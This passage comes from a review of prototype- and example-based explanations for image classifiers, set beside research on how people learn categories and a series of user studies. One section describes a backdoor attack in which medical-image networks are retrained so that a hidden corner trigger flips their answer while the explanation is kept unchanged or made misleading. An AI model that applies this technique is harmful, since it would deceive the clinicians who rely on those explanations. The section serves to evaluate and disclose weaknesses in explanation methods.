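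About 50 different people judged each photograph, and the models predict how their answers divide. If 30 people answer "cat" and 20 answer "dog", a model can predict that split without showing how any one person decided. Forward prediction also requires people to say how AlexNet or DenseNet would classify a photograph, and the study did not ask anyone to do this.

### When prototypes help before the labels arrive

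People often see many members of a category before they learn its name, as a child might with sparrows and pigeons. The machine-learning equivalent is semi-supervised learning, in which a program first organises unlabelled examples, then uses labels to classify new ones. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) examines when such a program benefits from assuming that the world contains prototypes.

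The researchers used two versions of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. Training the ordinary version pulls all the lists towards a single cloud. The other version groups them around a chosen number of prototypes, which start as random images and become blurred pictures of typical cases. Neither version uses labels during this training. The researchers then classified new images by the labels of the training images with the most similar lists.

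| Images | No prototypes | 20 prototypes | 500 prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Digits with noise that makes the categories overlap | 80.3% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| Photographs in all ten CIFAR-10 categories | 41.3% | 41.1% | 41.6% |
| The same, without the four most confusing categories | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.5% |

Prototypes helped when the categories were already fairly separate, as digits are, but made almost no difference on the full set of photographs. Zhang and colleagues then used the judgements from the CIFAR-10 experiment to find the four categories people disagreed about most (deer, cats, birds and aeroplanes). Without those four categories, prototypes raised accuracy by about 4 points. On digits with a lot of added noise, 20 prototypes were much worse than none, probably because 20 were too few to follow the more complicated boundaries.

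A program that forms prototypes without labels may also group images in ways people would not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might separate photographs with blue backgrounds from those with green ones, rather than deer from horses. When they allowed only ten prototypes for the ten digits, two digits had two prototypes each and two had none. Matching each new digit to its nearest prototype then classified 68% of them correctly. A display of those ten prototypes would not show a viewer that the two missing digits existed.

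These results apply to programs. They show that expecting prototypes can produce a more useful arrangement of the images, but the study did not vary the number of labels, so it does not show how few a learner would then need.

### Teaching with idealised examples

Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, argue that people often learn to recognise ordinary cases better from a cleaned-up set of examples than from an ordinary mixture that includes confusing ones. On their account, someone classifying a new case recalls only a few earlier ones, partly at random. A confusing case among them can lead to the wrong decision. Further practice doesn't fix this, because the person still recalls only a few cases at a time.

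Giguère and Love ran three experiments in which some participants trained on realistic examples and others on idealised ones. The first two used artificial visual categories, which the researchers idealised by making members of a category more alike, moving examples away from the boundary between categories, or correcting the feedback. In the third, people learned to predict baseball games from either real or idealised results. In an idealised season, for instance, the stronger team might always win. In all three experiments, people trained on idealised examples did better when tested on real ones.

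Idealised examples differ slightly from typical ones, because moving a category's members away from the boundary can make them more extreme than average. For example, a field guide may exaggerate the difference between two similar birds.

In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Kopeć and colleagues chose training examples by calculation rather than by intuition. They fitted the generalised context model to answers from one of Giguère and Love's experiments, then used an algorithm to search for the 20 training examples that would lead this simulated learner to make the fewest errors. The stimuli varied along one dimension from 0 to 1, with the boundary between the categories at 0.5.

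The fitted model shows why examples far from the boundary could help. Suppose the ten training items from one category sit at 0.1 and the ten from the other sit at 0.9. The simulated learner then classifies a new item at 0.7 correctly about 90% of the time. If the training items sit at 0.45 and 0.55 instead, the new item is similar to both groups, and accuracy falls to about 68%. Patil and colleagues also simulated a learner with ten times the capacity. That learner would be right more than 99% of the time with either training set, because it can make full use of a small difference in similarity.

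The researchers calculated the errors each learner would make on 60 test items. The labels were partly random, as the winners of baseball games are, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

| Training examples | Predicted errors, limited capacity | Predicted errors, high capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly on both sides | 26.1% | 21.6% |
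| Two clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| A random sample (average) | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Patil and colleagues taught people with these sets, and people did best with the examples chosen for a learner with limited capacity. This supports Giguère and Love's explanation as well as their practical advice, since the high-capacity model's results did not differ among the three designed sets.

Some algorithms for choosing prototypes do the opposite of what helped people. Zubek and Kuncheva describe the condensed nearest neighbour method, which starts by storing one training case and uses it to classify the others. It adds each case it misclassifies to the store and repeats the process until it classifies all the training data correctly. The store tends to fill with cases near the boundary between categories. These are useful to a program that compares every new case with all of them, but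 a person learning the categories from them would be studying the most confusing examples. Error editing instead deletes any case that its nearest neighbours would misclassify, which leaves a set closer to an idealised training set.

### Mammograms

Medical images are very different from the tables of real game results used in the baseball experiment. In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) taught people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous. They used a separate group's judgements to identify relatively unambiguous images. One group of learners trained only on these clear images, and another trained on a representative range. The learners who had seen only clear images were more accurate when tested on the full range, including harder images than any they had practised on.

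However, they had trouble with images very unlike the ones they had trained on. People can learn to recognise tumours similar to a typical example without learning how much tumours vary in appearance.

### When variety and contrast teach more

Robert Nosofsky and four colleagues (2017) measured how similar people judged pictures of igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks to be, and found that rocks within these large categories often looked unlike one another. Among igneous rocks, for example, obsidian is black and glassy, pumice is pale and full of holes, and granite is speckled, so an average of the three would not look like any of them.

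The researchers then taught people either compact or scattered categories of rock. Some participants learned only the large categories, while others also had to learn the subtypes. Learning only the large categories worked better for compact categories, while learning the subtypes as well worked better for scattered ones. A teacher therefore does better to split a scattered category into several small ones, each with its own typical members.

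In 2019, Nosofsky and three colleagues used an exemplar model to look for the best rocks to teach with, and compared four selections of training examples. People who saw a broad range from each category classified new rocks significantly better than people who trained repeatedly on a small set. Giguère and Love's idealised training mainly removed ambiguity, whereas the broad selection of rocks covered more of each category, so the two results may not conflict. A teacher can reduce ambiguity and still cover more of a category by choosing examples that vary widely but clearly belong to it.

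Contrast between categories can also help people learn them. Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork (2008) showed people six paintings by each of 12 artists. They showed some artists' paintings one after another and mixed the other artists' paintings together. People were better at recognising new paintings by the artists whose work had been mixed, probably because the mixture drew attention to the differences. Yet they rated seeing each artist's paintings together as more effective, even after a test on which most had done worse with that arrangement. An explanation that shows five typical paintings by the predicted artist could therefore feel more helpful but teach less than one that includes a similar artist's work.

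### Pointing to the feature that matters

A learner can look at a typical rock without noticing what makes it typical. Toshiya Miyatsu and colleagues (2019) taught people 12 categories of rock, with or without short descriptions of each category's main features, and then tested them on familiar and new rocks.

In the first experiment, the description appeared as a caption under the picture and didn't help. In the second, the researchers linked each description to the relevant part of the picture, and people who saw these classified new rocks significantly better than people who saw only the picture and its label. A third experiment found that the benefit remained two days later. People apparently needed to know both what to look for and where it was.

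This is the best support in the teaching literature for explanations that point to parts of an image. But a part-prototype supplies only half of what worked, because its box shows where to look but not what to look for. The people who described the rocks also knew which features geologists use. A network may rely on features that no expert would choose, in which case an expert's correct description of the bird would misstate what the network relied on.

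### Learning the birds and learning the classifier

All these teaching experiments scored people's answers against the true category. The examples that best teach people the category can be poor at teaching them to predict a classifier's output.

Suppose two species of bird differ only in bill length. Bills shorter than 20 mm belong to one species and longer ones to the other, but a classifier has learned to draw the line at 22 mm. It shows a typical member of each species, with bills of 13 mm and 27 mm. A viewer who puts the boundary halfway between them will draw it at 20 mm, which is the true boundary between the species. Given 100 photographs of birds with bills spread evenly between 10 and 30 mm, the viewer will identify all 100 correctly.

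The same viewer, asked to predict the classifier's answers, will get 90 right. The other ten are the birds with bills between 20 and 22 mm, exactly the ones the classifier gets wrong. The viewer has learned from the prototypes to identify all the birds correctly, but the prototypes don't show where the classifier makes mistakes.

The display could reveal the mistake by including a bird with a 21 mm bill and the classifier's wrong label for it. Idealised training would omit that example because it is close to the boundary and its label is wrong. MMD-critic might also omit it, since it does not select criticisms for being near the classifier's boundary. Bayesian teaching, by contrast, can select examples based on what a viewer is likely to infer from them about the classifier.

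Typical examples can reveal some mistakes, such as the reliance on bird feeders that Ana noticed. A class's prototypes may show a mistake that affects most of the class, but probably not one that affects only borderline cases.

According to the model that Patil and colleagues fitted, people with limited memory found examples near the boundary the hardest to learn from. A designer who wants to show where a classifier goes wrong may therefore have to use the examples that people find most confusing. This may matter less when the examples stay on screen and nobody has to recall them, but in the teaching experiments, people could no longer see the training examples when they were tested.

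## Technical tests of whether a displayed prototype shows what the model used

The invented classifier with the wrong cut-off at least compared bills, as its viewer did. A real network may compare photographs by something the viewer never notices, and so judge similarity differently from the viewer. Researchers can test for this without participants by altering a photograph or the network and recording how the similarity scores, boxes and answers change.

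### Photographs that look the same to people

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's displays make sense to people only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They tested both conditions on bird photographs.

For the first, they took photographs in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to a bird's head, and searched for faint noise that would move the match somewhere absurd. The noise could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8, which is too little for people to see. In one example, the noise made the head prototype match the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head in the original photograph, but the network still named the species correctly.

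To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs. At least one moved in 99.5% of photographs for one version of ProtoPNet and in 93.0% for another. This standard is generous, since moving one prototype anywhere counted as a success. Training the networks on photographs with added noise cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, respectively, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

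The second test is more worrying because it doesn't rely on noise designed to fool a particular network, which ordinary photographs don't contain. It used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint artefacts. The researchers heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, and left the rest alone. Something similar could happen by accident when a dataset combines images from several sources. The researchers then tested the network with the same species compressed, and again with no compression.

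| Network inside ProtoPNet | Same species compressed in the test | No compression in the test | Same species compressed, after the repair | No compression, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the compressed half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The network had probably learned that compression artefacts narrowed the choice to 100 species. Without them, the scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply, and different prototypes often ranked first. Ana could see the feeders in her prototypes, but the displays for the compressed photographs had shown one piece of a bird next to another, with no sign that compression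 mattered.

Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species, so that compression artefacts no longer indicated the species. This made the similarity scores much steadier but didn't solve the problem completely. It also requires someone to suspect that compression is a problem. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They worry most about medical images, where people are worse at spotting an absurd match than with birds.

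### Boxes in the wrong place

ProtoPNet draws its boxes by stretching a 7 × 7 map of similarities over the photograph. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so after many layers a cell's embedding can depend on the entire photograph, although a viewer will naturally assume that it describes only the cell's square. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates how much of the photograph each embedding can depend on, but never uses the result.

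To test the displays, they masked the pixels that each display marked as most important, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how much of the prototype's similarity score remained. If the display is right, the score should fall sharply. They compared the stretched map with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels that produced it. They also counted how many prototypes seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the marked pixels fell on the bird.

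| Network | Average similarity left after deletion, stretched map | The same, PRP | Prototypes that seem to show background, stretched map | The same, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19) | 41% | 39% | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | 39% | 31% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50) | 98% | 77% | 35.4% | 0.5% |

In ProtoTree, the pixels marked by the stretched map hardly mattered. More than a third of its prototypes seemed to show background such as branches, as did 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. The original display would therefore have led viewers to distrust the network for a fault it mostly didn't have. ProtoPNet's displays were less misleading, probably because the researchers had cropped its photographs around the bird, so even an imprecise map would usually mark the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite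 earlier work in which the same imprecision hid a real fault, a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark in the images.

Deleting even the area that PRP highlighted left 77% of ProtoTree's similarity score on average. The researchers had to delete about 7% of the photograph before the score fell below a fifth of its original value, so these prototypes seem to depend on a larger area than a small patch can show.

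Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed the photograph outside the box that marks the matching part and left the inside unchanged. They searched for the changes that would most reduce the score of the best-matching prototype. If the box contained everything that affected the score, the score would stay the same, but in one of their examples it fell by 75%.

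Their benchmark also records how far the box moves, how many prototypes of other species overtake the original one, and how much accuracy drops. To measure movement, it divides the area the old and new boxes share by the total area they cover, then subtracts the result from 1. If a box 100 pixels square moves 50 pixels sideways, the two boxes share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so the measure is about 0.67.

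ProtoPNet did worst of four networks on every measure except movement, and TesNet did best. TesNet stayed robust when Sacha and colleagues removed the training losses that keep its concepts apart. They therefore suspect that it is robust because it measures similarity by projecting patches onto a prototype rather than by distance.

Sacha and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes, so their results show that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not how much they usually do. The deletion test is better evidence about ordinary photographs. To fix the problem, Sacha and colleagues also show the network each training photograph a second time with everything outside the matched region masked, and penalise it if its similarity map changes. Together with random masking of training photographs, this improved the explanations of all four networks, but the second pass made training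 about 40% longer.

### Measuring which property matters

Even a box in the right place doesn't settle Goodman's question of the respect in which two things are similar. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, try to answer it by experimenting on the network. They make five copies of each photograph, each with one alteration: less contrast, paler colours, different hues, shapes warped by a wavy distortion, or fine texture smoothed away. They adjust the alterations so that each shifts the network's embeddings by the same amount on average, because a drastic change of hue could otherwise make hue look more important than it is.

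The network then compares the same patch with the prototype before and after each alteration. A property's importance is the drop in the similarity score:

φ = g − ĝ,

where g is the score for the original photograph and ĝ is the score for the altered one. If the score falls from 4.0 to 1.5 when the hue changes but only to 3.8 when the shape is warped, hue has an importance of 2.5 and shape 0.2.

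To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these drops over all the training photographs, weighted by the original scores:

Φ = Σₖ φₖgₖ / Σₖ gₖ,

where k runs over the photographs. The weights are needed because many photographs don't contain the feature at all, so altering them changes little. Suppose a change of hue lowers the score by 2.5 in a photograph that scored 4 and has no effect in one that scored 1. The plain average is 1.25, but the weighted average is 2.0, which better describes the photographs that contain the feature.

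One of their prototypes shows a bird's webbed feet. Hue was its most important property and shape mattered little, although a person would probably assume that the network looks for the shape of the webbing. The researchers looked at the photographs of other species that best matched this prototype and concluded that it stood for red feet rather than webbed ones. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but the birds that matched it had dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked almost alike, yet one relied mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

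This is a strong reply to the complaint that "this looks like that" leaves similarity unspecified, because it comes from the network's own scores rather than a person's guess. It also gives viewers a statement of what to look for, which was part of what helped people learn to classify rocks in the teaching experiments. But the word "hue" doesn't specify which colour matters or where it is. The alterations affect the whole photograph, so a pelican prototype that relies on hue might depend on the white neck, the orange beak or even the background.

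The researchers also chose the five properties in advance, mainly from research on human vision. Compression artefacts are not among them, though smoothing the texture might partly detect these. The properties overlap, because smoothing the texture can slightly change shapes. A general description of a prototype may also be wrong about a particular match. For example, one prototype relied mostly on shape overall but matched some photographs because of their hue, texture or contrast.

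These descriptions are hard to check because nobody knows the correct description for a trained network. Nauta and colleagues report that the scores from training and test photographs did not differ significantly, but their p-values are tiny, which would normally indicate a difference. They did not test whether the descriptions help users.

### What newer designs repair

Newer networks do better on several automatic scores. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced two of these scores, which use photographs in which people have marked the parts of each bird. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that match the same part, such as the head, in different photographs. The stability score is the percentage that still match the same part after the researchers add noise. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024)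 reports improvements over earlier methods of 3.8 to 9.4 points in consistency and 11 to 23.7 points in stability, depending on the underlying network.

PIP-Net is a part-prototype network trained to assign the same prototype to matching patches in two altered copies of a photograph. This is meant to bring its measure of similarity closer to what people see. Researchers often judge it by purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show the part most common among them. If nine of ten patches show a head and one shows a wing, purity is 0.9. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) reports that PIP-Net reaches 0.92 with ConvNeXt, a newer underlying network, but only 0.63 with ResNet-50.

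Some prototypes still mix features, such as throats and heads of different colours. Michalski and colleagues' method, YoursProtoP, lets a user sort the patches of such a prototype into two groups. It then copies the prototype and trains each copy on one group, without making the network less accurate. Purity alone would miss some of these mixtures. A prototype that matched five red heads and five blue ones would have a perfect purity of 1, because all ten patches show heads.

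A display can also omit most of the evidence. *Tell me why* (2025) reports that the prototypes shown often account for less than half of the prediction. If three displayed prototypes contribute 5 of a species' 12 points, for example, the display accounts for only 42% of the score. The paper proposes printing that percentage on the display, which would be an easy improvement.

A network can do well on one measure and badly on another, so Schlinge and colleagues assembled 22 measures, 13 of them new, to compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They located the prototypes with PRP instead of enlarging the similarity map to the size of the image. In one of their four datasets, the training and test photographs have different backgrounds, which let them check whether prototypes stay on the animal when its surroundings change.

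### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that a network's accuracy is weak evidence that its prototypes make sense. They trained ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, to classify birds. They then replaced each prototype with the piece of a car photograph that had the most similar embedding, and trained the network a little more. The best of three versions still named 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% when its prototypes were birds. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

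In one explanation, the network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of a possible 4. The network had already learned embeddings that separate bird species, and a headlight with nearly the same embedding as the old prototype could replace it. The display is faithful in the narrow sense that the network does compare the eye with the headlight, but their round shape and shine may not be why it rates them as similar.

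Anyone would notice cars among the prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek also used photographs of 13 bird species outside the 200 the network was learning, and the best version reached 85.6% accuracy. A viewer who saw a wing next to another wing would have little reason to suspect that the prototype came from a species the network could not name.

This substitution doesn't work on PIP-Net because PIP-Net doesn't tie its prototypes to stored training patches, so Baniecki and Biecek attacked it differently. They took networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays and retrained them to change their answer whenever a small patch, the trigger, appeared in a corner of the image. In one version, they also trained the network to give the same explanation as it would without the trigger. With ConvNeXt, this version changed the answer on 91.0% of skin images with a trigger, while ordinary accuracy fell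 only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In another version, the network gave new and misleading evidence for the changed answer, and the success rate was 97.3%.

Inspecting all the prototypes beforehand would not reveal the attack, because the images used to illustrate them contain no triggers. The attacker must control the network's training, and the attack sometimes failed for a particular corner or trigger, so the explanation marked the trigger. PIP-Net is also meant to abstain on unfamiliar images, but in Baniecki and Biecek's tests, the medical networks treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

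They recommend instead considering concept bottleneck models, which predict named features, such as "red feet", and then use those to choose the class. Named features can't be swapped for pieces of cars, and a reader can check each name against the image. But nobody had tried a hidden-trigger attack on these models, so their advantage against such attacks is still a conjecture.

### Passing the tests without being understood

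These tests are good at exposing unfaithful displays. If removing the marked pixels does not change the score, the score did not depend much on them, however convincing the match looks. But a network could pass the tests and still mislead people. Suppose a prototype shown as webbed feet actually responded to their hue. If it always matched a bird's feet, noise never moved it, and nothing outside the box affected its score, it would do well on consistency, stability and alignment. Yet a viewer would still expect it to respond to webbing. Printing "hue" next to the picture might correct that mistake, but only an experiment with people could establish whether it does.

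A failed test also doesn't prove that people can't predict the network. In Hoffmann and colleagues' noise test, the network kept naming the birds correctly while its boxes moved to absurd places. Someone who ignored the boxes and relied on a field guide, as Ana did, would have predicted every answer.

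## Experiments in which people see whole examples as prototypes

Researchers who explain classifiers by example have rarely tested their explanations on users. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson mention a survey of systems that pair a neural network with a program for comparing cases, in which only a handful of the papers included user tests. A survey of other case-based explanations found similarly few. Gates and colleagues also cite an early experiment by Pádraig Cunningham and colleagues, which supported the idea that people find example cases convincing.

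Later experiments have asked people to sort new cases, spot a classifier's errors or predict its answers. Several used nearest neighbours, so their results may not apply to class prototypes.

### Sorting recipes and photographs

Kim and colleagues tested the Bayesian Case Model on recipes because sorting recipes takes no special training. The model had grouped recipes into clusters by their ingredients, with one real recipe as the prototype of each cluster. Each of 24 participants received 16 recipes, described only by their ingredients, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters.

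For eight of the recipes, participants saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. For the other eight, they saw each cluster's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model that describes a cluster by how common each ingredient is in it. Both kinds of list were the same length, and half the participants saw the prototypes first.

People chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with prototypes (about 165 times out of 192) and 71.3% of the time with LDA's lists (about 137 out of 192). They took about half a minute per recipe with either. When asked, they showed no significant preference, and Kim and colleagues suggest that people did not realise they had done better with the prototypes.

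A real recipe may help because it shows which ingredients go together. A list of the most common ingredients in chili might include both beef and turkey, though few cooks would use both in one pot.

To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues reran LDA until its clusters were recognisable, and both programs put every test recipe in the same cluster as two human judges did. The difference in accuracy therefore probably came from how the clusters were described. But because the programs made no mistakes on the test recipes, somebody who recognised a chili from their own cooking would score as well as somebody who had worked out how the program grouped recipes. The experiment measured how well people learned the categories and did not involve a classifier's decisions.

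The display also left out the program's marks for important features. In the chili cluster, the marked features were beer, chili powder and tomato. Kim and colleagues rely on those marks to answer the question "similar in what respect?", so the experiment did not test their answer.

The experiment also had no control group without explanations. This matters less than usual, because in this task such a group could only have guessed. A group shown a randomly chosen recipe from each cluster would have been a more useful control, because any real chili recipe might have helped as much as the typical one.

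The statistics also need some caution. Kim and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 12.15, almost exactly what the standard test gives if we treat all 384 answers as independent. But the answers came from 24 people, and a keen cook would probably do well on most of the recipes. Comparing each person's two scores would be a better test.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo did include randomly chosen examples when they tested MMD-critic, but on a tiny scale. Participants saw photographs of six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of the groups. Each group appeared in one of four ways:

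| What people saw for each group | Average accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of images, chosen at random | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 images | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three displays contained the same number of images, so criticisms replaced some of the prototypes. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes. This is plausible, because contrast and variety also helped people in some of the teaching experiments.

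However, only four people took part, all men. Each answered 18 questions that counted, for a total of 72 answers, or about 18 per display. The 12.5 points gained by adding criticisms therefore amount to about two answers. Even the number of participants is uncertain, because Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's slides give it as three. They called the study a pilot and planned a larger one, and Jitkrittum raised the small sample as a question for discussion.

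The pilot in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* compared prototypes with random images but did not make the same comparison for criticisms. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers also noted that people might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms, in which case the method for choosing them would have contributed nothing.

Like the recipe experiment, the pilot by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo measured how well people learned the categories. The groups were real kinds of animal, so a correct answer was the true kind and not a classifier's output. The paper defines a method as interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently, which sounds like forward prediction, but the pilot did not test this.

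### When examples make a mistake look better

Eoin Kenny, Courtney Ford, Mark Keane and their colleagues have run the largest series of experiments on whether examples help people judge a classifier's answers. Their examples were nearest neighbours. After a network labels a handwritten digit, a second program searches the training data for the most similar digits, giving more weight to the features that influenced the network's answer. The researchers call the network and the second program a twin system.

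*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with a total of 349 people, who rated whether a network had correctly labelled handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. In both, people who saw the neighbours rated the network's mistakes as more correct than people who didn't. People also trusted the network less when it mislabelled more than 4% of the digits. By contrast, *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, a 2021 journal article by Kenny, Ford and colleagues, found that the explanations affected only how people perceived errors.

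Suppose somebody writes a 4 with a nearly closed top, the network labels it 9, and the neighbours shown are three 9s of much the same shape. A viewer may still read the digit as a 4 but see why the network got it wrong, which is reasonable and perhaps even a sign of understanding. Or the viewer may start to doubt that it is a 4. Both responses raise the viewer's rating of correctness, so that rating alone can't distinguish them.

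According to *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), people in the earlier experiments still recognised the mistakes as mistakes, which favours the first reading. But they had all been reading these digits since childhood, and Ford and Keane wanted to know what happens when people don't know the subject.

Ninety-six native English speakers rated labels for ordinary digits and for digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. There were 21 items of each kind, of which the network had labelled nine wrongly. Each item came with three nearest neighbours. Before each set, participants saw the average image of every digit, labelled with its name.

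| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that people recognised as correct | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong labels, where 5 means "strongly agree" that the label is correct | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness of the neighbours for correct labels, out of 5 | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Average helpfulness of the neighbours for wrong labels, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

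People spent about 15 seconds on each wrong label with either script, but with Kannada they missed more than half of the errors. They still rated the neighbours shown with those errors as fairly helpful, and slightly more helpful than those shown with familiar digits. Their trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the two scripts.

Every participant had seen the average images, which are prototypes in the sense that many psychologists use, but these evidently weren't enough. Someone who has seen one average Kannada 3 knows roughly what a 3 looks like, but not how far the loop can open before it becomes another digit. Hampton described this difficulty with the example of the basketball and the watermelon, and showing people three neighbours apparently didn't solve it either.

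Everyone in this experiment saw neighbours, however, so we cannot tell whether the neighbours helped or did harm. Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not improve people's ability to spot errors in the unfamiliar script, but establishing that would have required a comparison group that saw the Kannada digits alone. The experiment does show that people can see explanations, consider them helpful, and still miss most of a classifier's mistakes.

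We also do not know how prototypes would have affected these ratings. The neighbours of the odd 4 are equally odd 9s, which make the mistake look natural. A prototype of the class would be a neat 9, which might make the difference from the 4 easier to see.

### Predicting what the classifier will answer

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, measured forward prediction by asking 149 participants to predict whether a classifier would label each of a series of photographs as related to baseball. Most of the photographs unrelated to baseball showed other sports. Participants also gave their own answer for each photograph, and then learned the classifier's answer.

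Everyone worked through three blocks of 20 photographs. In the first block, they saw only the photographs. In the second and third, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 in each block. Somebody who could recognise baseball and always expected the classifier to be right would therefore score 14.

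| | Correct predictions without neighbours, out of 20 | Correct predictions with neighbours, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First block (neither group saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The advantage in the third block was highly significant (p < 0.0001), so the neighbours helped. But they only raised people's scores to about what they could have got by assuming the classifier was always right. The control group scored lower than that, apparently because people tried to guess where the classifier would go wrong and often guessed badly. This is a good reason to report the score of a simple strategy as well as that of a control group.

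People may also have improved without learning much about the classifier. They did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer. If three of the four neighbours show baseball, a participant can predict "baseball" by counting them, without knowing which features the classifier uses. Some participants did more than count. One successful participant had expected bats and gloves to matter, but came to think that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more.

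The neighbours were also only an approximate guide to the classifier. The classifier represented each photograph with 4,096 numbers, but the researchers compressed these to two before searching for neighbours. Two photographs could therefore be close together after compression but much further apart by the numbers that the classifier used.

People who were shown neighbours became better at predicting the classifier but worse at judging the photographs for themselves, which Glasgow and colleagues did not expect. Before seeing any neighbours, this group recognised baseball correctly 98.9% of the time. With neighbours on the screen, this fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the control group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to classify the photographs as the machine did.

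Participants answered both questions about each photograph one after the other, so a simpler explanation may be that some let the neighbours influence both answers. Either way, this matters for anyone who uses a classifier as a second opinion. A doctor who looks at a scan together with its neighbours might predict the classifier's answer well but lose some of the independence needed to correct its mistakes.

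### Choosing examples to change what people believe

Prototypes and neighbours are chosen for their place in the data. Bayesian teaching instead chooses examples for their effect on the person who sees them. It treats the explanation as a lesson, in which a teacher wants a learner to reach a particular belief θ, for instance a correct belief about how a classifier works. The probability of showing a set of examples D is

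P(show D | θ) ∝ P(learner believes θ | D) × P(D).

The first term on the right is how strongly a learner would believe θ after seeing the examples. The second is how likely the teacher would be to show those examples regardless of θ, which is the same for all examples if the teacher has no preference.

The classifier in the earlier example separates two species by bill length and draws the line at 22 mm instead of the true 20 mm. Suppose a viewer who knows the birds thinks it 90% likely that the classifier uses 20 mm and 10% likely that it uses 22 mm. The teacher can show the viewer one of three birds, with the classifier's label.

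Birds with bills of 13 mm and 27 mm get the same labels with either cut-off, so neither changes the viewer's mind, and belief in 22 mm stays at 10%. The third bird has a bill of 21 mm, and the classifier puts it in the short-billed species. A classifier with a 22 mm cut-off would always do this. Suppose that the viewer thinks one with a 20 mm cut-off would do it by accident 5% of the time. The viewer's belief in 22 mm then becomes

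(0.10 × 1)/(0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

If the teacher has no other preference, the probability that it shows the 21 mm bird is 0.69/(0.69 + 0.10 + 0.10), or about 78%. A Bayesian teacher is therefore most likely to show the borderline bird with the wrong label.

The method depends on the software accurately estimating what people already believe and how they will react to an example. If the viewer had started with no idea where the line was, the two typical birds would have taught them a lot.

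Scott Yang, Tomas Folke, Patrick Shafto and two colleagues tested this on people in 2021. A year later, they published the theory that people project their own beliefs onto an AI. Participants in the 2021 experiment predicted which of two labels an image classifier would choose. Without help, they expected it to answer as they would. Examples selected by Bayesian teaching weakened that expectation and improved their predictions.

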